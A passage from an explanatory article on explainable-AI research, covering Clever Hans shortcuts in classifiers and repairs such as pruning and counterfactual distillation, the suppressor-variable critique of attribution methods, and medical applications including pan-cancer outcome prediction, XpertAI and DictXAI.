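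They then switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths such detail away. The share of defects the detector missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent, and its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. The F1 score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

The repairs were simple. Blurring the input brought the F1 scores under the new conditions to 0.93 for D2Neighbors and 0.96 for PatchCore. In CLIP, the team removed the parts of an early layer that responded most strongly to text, and the logo then made almost no difference. They argue for fixing the foundation model, because otherwise the developers of every application have to repeat the work. However, a feature that is an artefact in one task may be essential in another. Making CLIP less responsive to text helps with trucks, but it would probably hurt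 an application that has to read signs. The preprint doesn't report results for repaired models on the X-rays or the fish.

Kauffmann and colleagues describe their study as the first to show that the Clever Hans effect is widespread in unsupervised learning. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found the effect in every anomaly detection model it examined, at least in some cases.

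### Pruning what the user has not checked

All these repairs require someone to find the artefact first. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023; published in *Information Fusion* in 2024) addresses the case where the user cannot find it because they have downloaded a model and have only a few hundred images of their own, none with the artefact. The predictions are right and the heatmaps look sensible on these images, but the model may still fail on the first picture with a watermark, since the user has only checked explanations for images without one.

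Their remedy is to weaken whatever the approved examples do not use. They look for new weights that preserve the relevances on those examples while making the model less sensitive to everything else. With some simplifying assumptions, this leads to a short procedure:

1. Run the approved examples through the network and record each neuron's activation aᵢ.
2. Calculate the average of aᵢ² over the examples, written E[aᵢ²].
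3. From then on, multiply the neuron's activation by cᵢ = E[aᵢ²] / (E[aᵢ²] + λ), where λ sets the strength of the pruning.

With λ = 1, a neuron whose mean squared activation is 9 keeps 90 per cent of its output, and one that never responded to the approved examples is switched off. The final formula contains no relevance scores. Explanations are used to justify the formula and to check the examples.

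One neuron may respond to both horses and watermarks, so PCA-EGEM, the better version of the method, prunes combinations of neurons. It finds the principal components of the activations, the directions in which they vary most across the approved examples. It then shrinks the components with little variation and converts the result back to neuron activations. Linhardt and colleagues chose the strongest pruning that reduced accuracy on held-out clean data by at most 5 per cent.

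In one experiment, they added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive film reviews in a training set. The resulting model classified 92.4 per cent of ordinary test reviews correctly, but only 50 per cent, no better than guessing, when every review ended with the sentence. After they pruned the model using 2,000 clean reviews, it classified 90.1 per cent correctly on the ordinary test and 88.8 per cent when every review ended with the sentence.

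Results on images varied. For skin lesion images, where the artefact was coloured patches, PCA-EGEM was the only method to improve accuracy on contaminated images by more than 10 percentage points, though it did not completely remove the patches' effect. When the artefact was a grey frame around pictures of mountain bikes, no method improved on the original model.

Pruning can also remove useful features that the approved examples lack. In a model that detects blond hair, pruning reduced the influence of shirt collars, which had counted against "blond", and the model then found more of the blond men. But it found fewer blond people who wore hats or appeared in blurred pictures, where the hair is hard to see and indirect clues had helped. Linhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on representative examples, accurate explanations and users who interpret those explanations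 correctly.

### Repair with generated counterexamples

In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) generate examples of the cases missing from the data. Montavon is again the last author. The method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), first appeared in a 2023 workshop paper. It uses counterfactuals, which are images altered just enough to change the model's answer.

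A model trained on few pictures of blond men may use sex as a clue to hair colour. When a generator alters a picture of a blond woman until the model classifies it as "not blond", the result may be a blond man. A "teacher", who can be a person, compares the two pictures and sees that the hair has not changed. The new picture then goes into the training data with the label "blond", and the model is trained again. This exposes the flaw and adds examples of blond men. After each round, Bender and colleagues measure the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as genuine changes of class, and they keep the model with the highest share.

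Counterfactuals can also show flaws that heatmaps miss, such as a reliance on size, colour or the absence of something. One dataset, assembled with co-authors at the chemical company BASF, contains 1,507 images of ovarian follicles from toxicity tests on rats. The layers of cells around the egg determine a follicle's stage, but more mature follicles also tend to be larger. The counterfactuals changed the follicle's size until the model was repaired, and then changed the cells inside it.

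The next table gives accuracy, in per cent, averaged over the four groups. In every dataset except the follicle data, the artefact's correlation with the class was set at 0.96, and the methods had 1,000 images to work with.

| Task | Artefact | Original | Best rival method | CFKD |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Brightness of a square | Background | 51.1 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
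| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7 | 77.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital | 55.3 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicle stage | Size | 65.9 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

The rival methods that needed to know which images contained the artefact received perfect labels. CFKD had an advantage too, because the teacher in most experiments was a second network trained on data without the artificial correlation. Anyone who had such a network could use it instead. Bender and colleagues tested a human teacher only on the artificial squares, with a weaker correlation of 0.6. The human teacher improved the model, though less than the network did, while a teacher that answered at random ruined the model. The generator also mattered, since CFKD did not improve the model for squares with two of the three older generators tested.

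Delzer and Bender (2026) again found CFKD the most consistent of the methods they compared in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Both had worked on CFKD, so the result is not an independent confirmation.

### Whether explanations help people find flaws

Independent evidence on human users is less encouraging. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on a text tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background. They asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before, and only some knew about possible artefacts.

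Participants who did not know gave the flawed models a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds tested. The explanations made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the models. Among participants who did know, only users of TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to concepts chosen in advance, gave a median rating below 3. With heatmaps, the median was 3.

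Adebayo and colleagues also compared heatmaps from flawed and sound models. On images without the tag, three of the four attribution methods gave only weakly similar heatmaps for the two kinds of model, with similarity scores from 0.32 to 0.42. However, a user who has only the flawed model cannot make this comparison. On images with the tag, heatmaps often highlighted the tag even when the model did not rely on it, so they can also raise false alarms.

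The study did not test LRP, SpRAy or counterfactuals, so it does not settle how well the Berlin group's methods work. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about some explanations, using a metric for how well they reveal unknown artefacts. But people may still miss a difference that a metric detects. In a comparison with 118 non-experts, described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, counterfactuals did better than LRP on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The comparison did not measure whether participants could find flaws in the model, and greater trust would be harmful if the model were flawed.

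Better ways of choosing what people inspect may help, as SpRAy did with the aeroplanes. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) takes a similar approach to sound, collecting patterns that recur across many explanations and presenting them to a person. In tests with planted artefacts, this exposed a model that used laughter to predict applause. Delzer and Bender report that SpRAy has trouble with complex features and very rare groups. In their main experiments, each rare group had only eight training images and two validation images, which also made it hard to tell whether a repair had worked.

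## Explanations for medicine and science: the Charité group

Developers use explanations to check whether their model is sound, whereas doctors and biologists are usually more interested in the patient or the disease. When Montavon took up his post at the Charité, he told BIFOLD that his group would develop explanations that are "informative and actionable for medical experts" and that work with the models now used in diagnosis and research. He also helped organise a track on "Actionable Explainable AI" at the 2025 world conference on XAI, according to BIFOLD's *XAI 2025*.

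The group belongs to the Charité's new Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine, which Alexander Meyer heads. The institute plans to place data scientists in the clinics and test AI systems in clinical studies, according to the German Centre for Cardiovascular Research (DZHK) news item *Alexander Meyer takes over professorship for artificial intelligence in medicine*.

Montavon started with three medical projects. In one, he continues a collaboration with researchers in Munich and Essen to find markers for cancer diagnosis and prognosis. The other two aim to identify clinical variables that predict how heart patients will fare and to infer which genes regulate which others. He also works with the Charité cardiologist Titus Kühne on heart failure, particularly of the right ventricle. BIFOLD advertised a three-year research post on this project, starting in January 2025, with tasks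 that include building a prototype for clinicians and testing the models on independent data.

Montavon's profile, his talk abstract and the joint papers described below do not discuss AI regulation or wider AI risk, except for passing remarks that explanations can help meet legal requirements.

### From the model to the disease

Montavon argues that XAI can be used to identify relationships between inputs and outcomes in the system being modelled, as well as to check models. He makes this case in the abstract of *Uncovering Input-Target Associations with Explainable AI*, a talk at the Max Delbrück Center, a biomedical research institute in Berlin. A basic correlation analysis turns up many weak correlates. According to the abstract, a powerful model combined with an XAI method can filter these out and find the most predictive combinations of inputs. His examples come from cancer research.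 The talk also covered what makes a prediction uncertain, for instance in electricity markets.

This argument holds only if the explanation correctly identifies what the model uses and what the model uses reveals something about the disease. Stefan Haufe, who like Montavon has worked at both TU Berlin and the Charité, disputes the second condition. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) that popular attribution methods systematically give importance to variables that have no connection with the outcome.

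One of their examples needs only two variables. A measurement X₁ equals the quantity of interest Y minus a disturbance X₂, and X₂ is independent of Y. The best model adds the disturbance back:

output = X₁ + X₂ = Y

If Y = 3 and X₂ = 2, then X₁ = 1. The basic LRP rule gives X₁ a relevance of 1 and X₂ a relevance of 2, so two thirds of the relevance goes to X₂, which on its own contains no information about Y.

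Variables like X₂ are called suppressors. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may need a patient's age to interpret the reading. A doctor who sees high relevance for age could wrongly conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) makes the same point about a model that predicts loan defaults.

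Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property: a method should assign importance to a feature only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. LRP and deep Taylor decomposition fail it, as do the widely used methods LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues derived formulas for a range of methods on a two-variable problem with correlated noise, and found that most of the methods assigned importance to the suppressor. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), reached a similar result by experiment. Müller co-wrote it, so the criticism comes partly from Montavon's own collaborators.

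Pixel flipping and similar tests cannot detect the problem. Removing X₂ makes the model perform worse, so these tests count the relevance of X₂ as correct.

Assigning relevance to X₂ is correct in the sense that the model uses X₂ and could not recover Y without it. It is a mistake, however, to read that relevance as a fact about the disease. The example does not refute Montavon's claim in the abstract, which is about predictive combinations, because X₁ and X₂ together predict Y perfectly. But it does show that when a variable belongs to such a combination, this is weak evidence that the variable itself is related to the disease.

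The proposed requirement would also exclude features that are informative only in combination. Suppose Y is 1 when two fair coins land differently and 0 when they land the same way. Neither coin alone is associated with Y, but together they determine it. The requirement would forbid assigning importance to either coin, although researchers hope to discover this kind of interaction with XAI. The Pattern method, which Haufe and colleagues recommend for linear models, has the same problem. It relates the model's output to each input separately, so it correctly assigns no importance to X₂, but it would also assign none to the coins.

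Causal conclusions require more than an association. In the example, X₁ is associated with Y, but changing X₁ would not change Y either, because X₁ is an effect of Y. Treating a symptom can likewise lower a model's predicted risk without curing the disease. Haufe and colleagues conclude that one cannot interpret a model without knowing how its data came about. They want researchers to define the question formally and then test their methods on artificial data whose correct explanation is known.

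### Predicting the course of cancer

The largest medical study with published results is *Decoding pan-cancer treatment outcomes using multimodal real-world data and explainable artificial intelligence* (Keyl, Keyl et al., 2025), which BIFOLD covered in a news item in January 2025. It used records of 15,726 patients with 38 types of solid tumour, all of whom had received drug treatment for cancer at University Hospital Essen between 2007 and 2022. Montavon is third of the 38 authors, and the paper appeared two months before he started at the Charité.

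The team described each patient by 350 variables recorded before treatment, including laboratory results, earlier diagnoses, tumour mutations and the amounts of fat and muscle visible on CT scans. One neural network predicted the risk of death and another the risk of death or a change of treatment. LRP then divided each patient's predicted risk among the variables, assigning positive relevance to those that raised it.

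Missing values are a problem for such a method because a network may treat "not measured" as a measurement of zero. The team entered each incomplete variable as a pair, x and 1 − x, and used (0, 0) when the value was missing. Because LRP distributes relevance in proportion to activation, a missing value receives no relevance.

In about 76 per cent of comparable pairs of patients, the survival network gave the higher risk to the one who died sooner, where guessing would achieve 50 per cent. Averaged over the individual cancer types, the figure was 75 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the standard tumour stage and 69 per cent for a simpler statistical model with ten variables. Training on all cancers together worked better than training on each type separately, which gave 72 per cent.

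LRP attributed 90 per cent of the relevance to 114 of the 350 variables. The most important were C-reactive protein (a sign of inflammation), the thyroid hormone fT3, the patient's general fitness, the presence of metastases and the enzyme LDH. Most of these are established markers, but Keyl and colleagues suggest that doctors may underrate fT3. The same value could affect the prediction differently in different patients. For example, high C-reactive protein raised the predicted risk more when the patient had few blood platelets. Of 8,294 pairs of variables, 1,373 showed a significant interaction of this kind.

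To check the results, the team applied the same approach to 3,288 US patients with advanced lung cancer. The variables had very similar effects in the two groups (correlation 0.9), but the interactions between variables agreed less closely (0.59). The US data covered only 18 variables and one type of cancer, so most of the findings remain untested outside Essen.

Keyl and colleagues also compared the LRP results with Cox models, a standard method for survival data, each fitted to a single variable. This comparison bears on Haufe's objection because a pure suppressor would have no effect in such a model. Across all the variables compared in the Essen data, the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.85, which suggests that suppressors do not dominate the explanations. Any particular variable could still be a suppressor, so fT3 would need its own check.

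The comparison does not correct for confounding, where something else affects both the variable and the outcome. In the Essen data, a diagnosis of gastritis lowered the predicted risk. Keyl and colleagues suspect that doctors record such minor conditions mainly when nothing more urgent is wrong, and do not believe that gastritis itself helps cancer patients. They urge particular caution about the relevance of treatments, because doctors chose these for each patient rather than assigning them at random. In their view, such studies can suggest hypotheses and help design clinical trials but cannot replace them.

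The paper presents individual risk profiles as a "clinician's guide". One patient's high C-reactive protein, normally a warning sign, did not raise the patient's predicted risk, possibly because of a high platelet count and low urea nitrogen. Such profiles are informative, but whether they help doctors make better decisions is an open question. The study used past records and did not test this.

Two later papers continue this work. In *Neural interaction explainable AI predicts drug response across cancers*, Keyl, Keyl and colleagues (2025) model how drugs and genes interact and look for patterns of gene activity linked with drug response. Montavon is tenth of the twelve authors. In a July 2026 preprint, Philipp Keyl, Niklas Kiermeyer and colleagues use a transformer to model the whole course of treatment instead of a snapshot before treatment. BIFOLD lists Montavon as 55th of the preprint's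 70 authors.

### Asking a more precise question

An explanation of why a predicted risk, price or temperature is high depends on what it is compared with. A classifier has a natural reference point in the boundary between its classes, but for a model that predicts a quantity, "Why is the output above 0?" and "Why is it above 50?" can have different answers. *XpertAI* (Letzgus, Müller and Montavon, 2024) introduced a method for asking either question. The method won the 2025 conference award.

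XpertAI splits the output y into slices of width τ, called range experts. With τ = 25, an output of 60 becomes 25 + 25 + 10. To find out why the output is above 50, the user explains only the last slice, and the relevance adds up to 10 instead of 60. Users can also combine slices with different weights.

LRP needs an extra step here because all the slices depend on one output neuron, so it would produce the same heatmap for each, differing only in strength. Letzgus and colleagues therefore train a replacement for the final part of the network, with a separate output for each slice. They also train it with some activations randomly switched off, so that it relies on the same features as the original. If this training goes badly, the explanation describes the replacement rather than the original model.

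One of their models predicted the ratings of about 1,700 Spanish red wines. In an ordinary explanation, price was by far the most important reason for an excellent rating. With XpertAI, price mattered most in distinguishing excellent wines from poor ones, but hardly at all in distinguishing them from good ones.

To test the methods against known answers, the researchers added losses to wind turbine data as if the turbine were not quite facing the wind. They then checked how much of the lost output each method attributed to the misalignment. Standard LRP systematically overestimated the losses, while XpertAI was much closer on average. In occlusion tests on five datasets, XpertAI improved LRP's scores by 2.5 to 50.7 per cent.

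### Explaining with known patterns

Relevance scores for individual pixels or points on a curve are often of little use to experts. A cardiologist thinks about the width and shape of a wave, and a microbiologist wants the names of bacteria. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with DictXAI, which explains predictions using a "dictionary" of patterns chosen in advance. Montavon is the last of the six authors.

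The method has three steps.

1. Write the input x as a sum of patterns dⱼ with weights αⱼ, using as few patterns as possible. This means minimising ½‖Σⱼ αⱼdⱼ − x‖² + λ Σⱼ |αⱼ|. The first term penalises a poor match and the second penalises large weights, which drives many of them to zero.
2. Add whatever the patterns miss as a remainder, d₀. The sum now equals x exactly, so the unchanged model gives exactly the same prediction.
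3. Attribute the prediction to the inputs as usual, then divide each input's relevance among the patterns in proportion to what they contributed to that input.

Take an input x = (10, 2) and a model that outputs half the sum of its inputs, which is 6. The dictionary contains the patterns (1, 1) and (1, 0). With λ = 1, the first step gives them weights of 2 and 7:

(10, 2) = 2 · (1, 1) + 7 · (1, 0) + (1, 0)

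The last term is the remainder. LRP gives the two inputs relevances of 5 and 1. The first pattern supplied 2 of the 10 units in the first input and all of the second, so it receives 1 + 1 = 2. The second pattern receives 3.5 and the remainder receives 0.5, so the total is again 6.

A dictionary can come from training data, a formula or laboratory measurements. Its patterns mean the same thing for every model, so users can compare models directly, which they cannot do with a network's neurons. However, the explanation depends on the dictionary. If a pattern is missing, its relevance goes to the remainder or to similar patterns.

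Schnake and colleagues first used DictXAI to remove a Clever Hans effect from images of handwritten digits. They added an artificial watermark to every training image of a 6 and trained small networks on these images. The dictionary contained 400 patterns learned from the same images. The team ranked the patterns by how much of their relevance fell on the watermark, removed the highest-ranked ones from the images and trained again. In the final test, the watermark appeared equally often with every digit.

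| Watermark | Patterns removed with DictXAI (%) | Pixels removed with LRP (%) | DictXAI's gap to training on clean data (points) |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Horizontal stripe | 2.8 | 7.5 | 0.7 |
| Dotted line | 5.8 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Signature | 1.0 | 5.7 | 0.2 |

Each method reached its best accuracy at the percentages given, which for DictXAI correspond to about 11, 23 and 4 patterns. Other methods, which used wavelets, frequencies or square patches, did much worse on the stripe and the dotted line.

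The task was easier than it would be in practice because the researchers gave DictXAI the exact location of the watermark and used accuracy on the test images to identify the best number of patterns. The paper's main text describes the last step as training new networks from scratch, but the supplement describes it as further training of the existing ones. The difference matters because Schnake and colleagues argue that cleaning the data keeps the flaw out of all future models, and only new networks would test that directly.

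The second test used 104,212 ten-second heart traces. A network classified the QRS complex, the sharp spike produced when the heart's main chambers are activated, as narrow (at most 85 milliseconds) or wide (at least 105). It was 95.03 per cent accurate, but the team had excluded all borderline cases. Ordinary LRP mostly highlighted the tall parts of the trace, which gave little information about width. DictXAI, using 300,000 wave shapes of different widths and positions, indicated that the network detected wide complexes and classified a trace as narrow when it detected none.

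If so, noise that hides a wide complex should push the answer towards "narrow". When the researchers added random noise, moderate amounts had this effect, but extreme amounts reversed it. The network could therefore miss a sign of heart disease in a poor recording, such as one from a wearable device. This is better evidence than a plausible heatmap, because the explanation led to a prediction that could have failed. The conclusion also concerns only the model, so Haufe's objection does not apply. But it is based on one network and one kind of artificial noise.

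For the third test, the team measured 48 mass spectra for each of 23 separately grown microbes and used all 1,104 as the dictionary. They then examined why a computer would judge two mixtures of microbes to be similar. With raw spectra, the similarity was spread over many pairs of microbes, including some microbes that were not in the mixtures. After the team filtered out the broad background, nearly all the similarity came from microbes present in both mixtures, such as *Clostridium tertium*. A researcher could use this comparison to choose a filter without labelled data. The biological interpretation has independent support because the patterns correspond to real organisms and the team knew what was in the mixtures. However, the paper illustrates the result with only one pair of mixtures and does not report how often the method identifies the right microbes.

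DictXAI currently works only for inputs of a fixed size, which excludes raw text and images of varying dimensions. Larger inputs can also require exponentially more patterns to keep the same level of detail.
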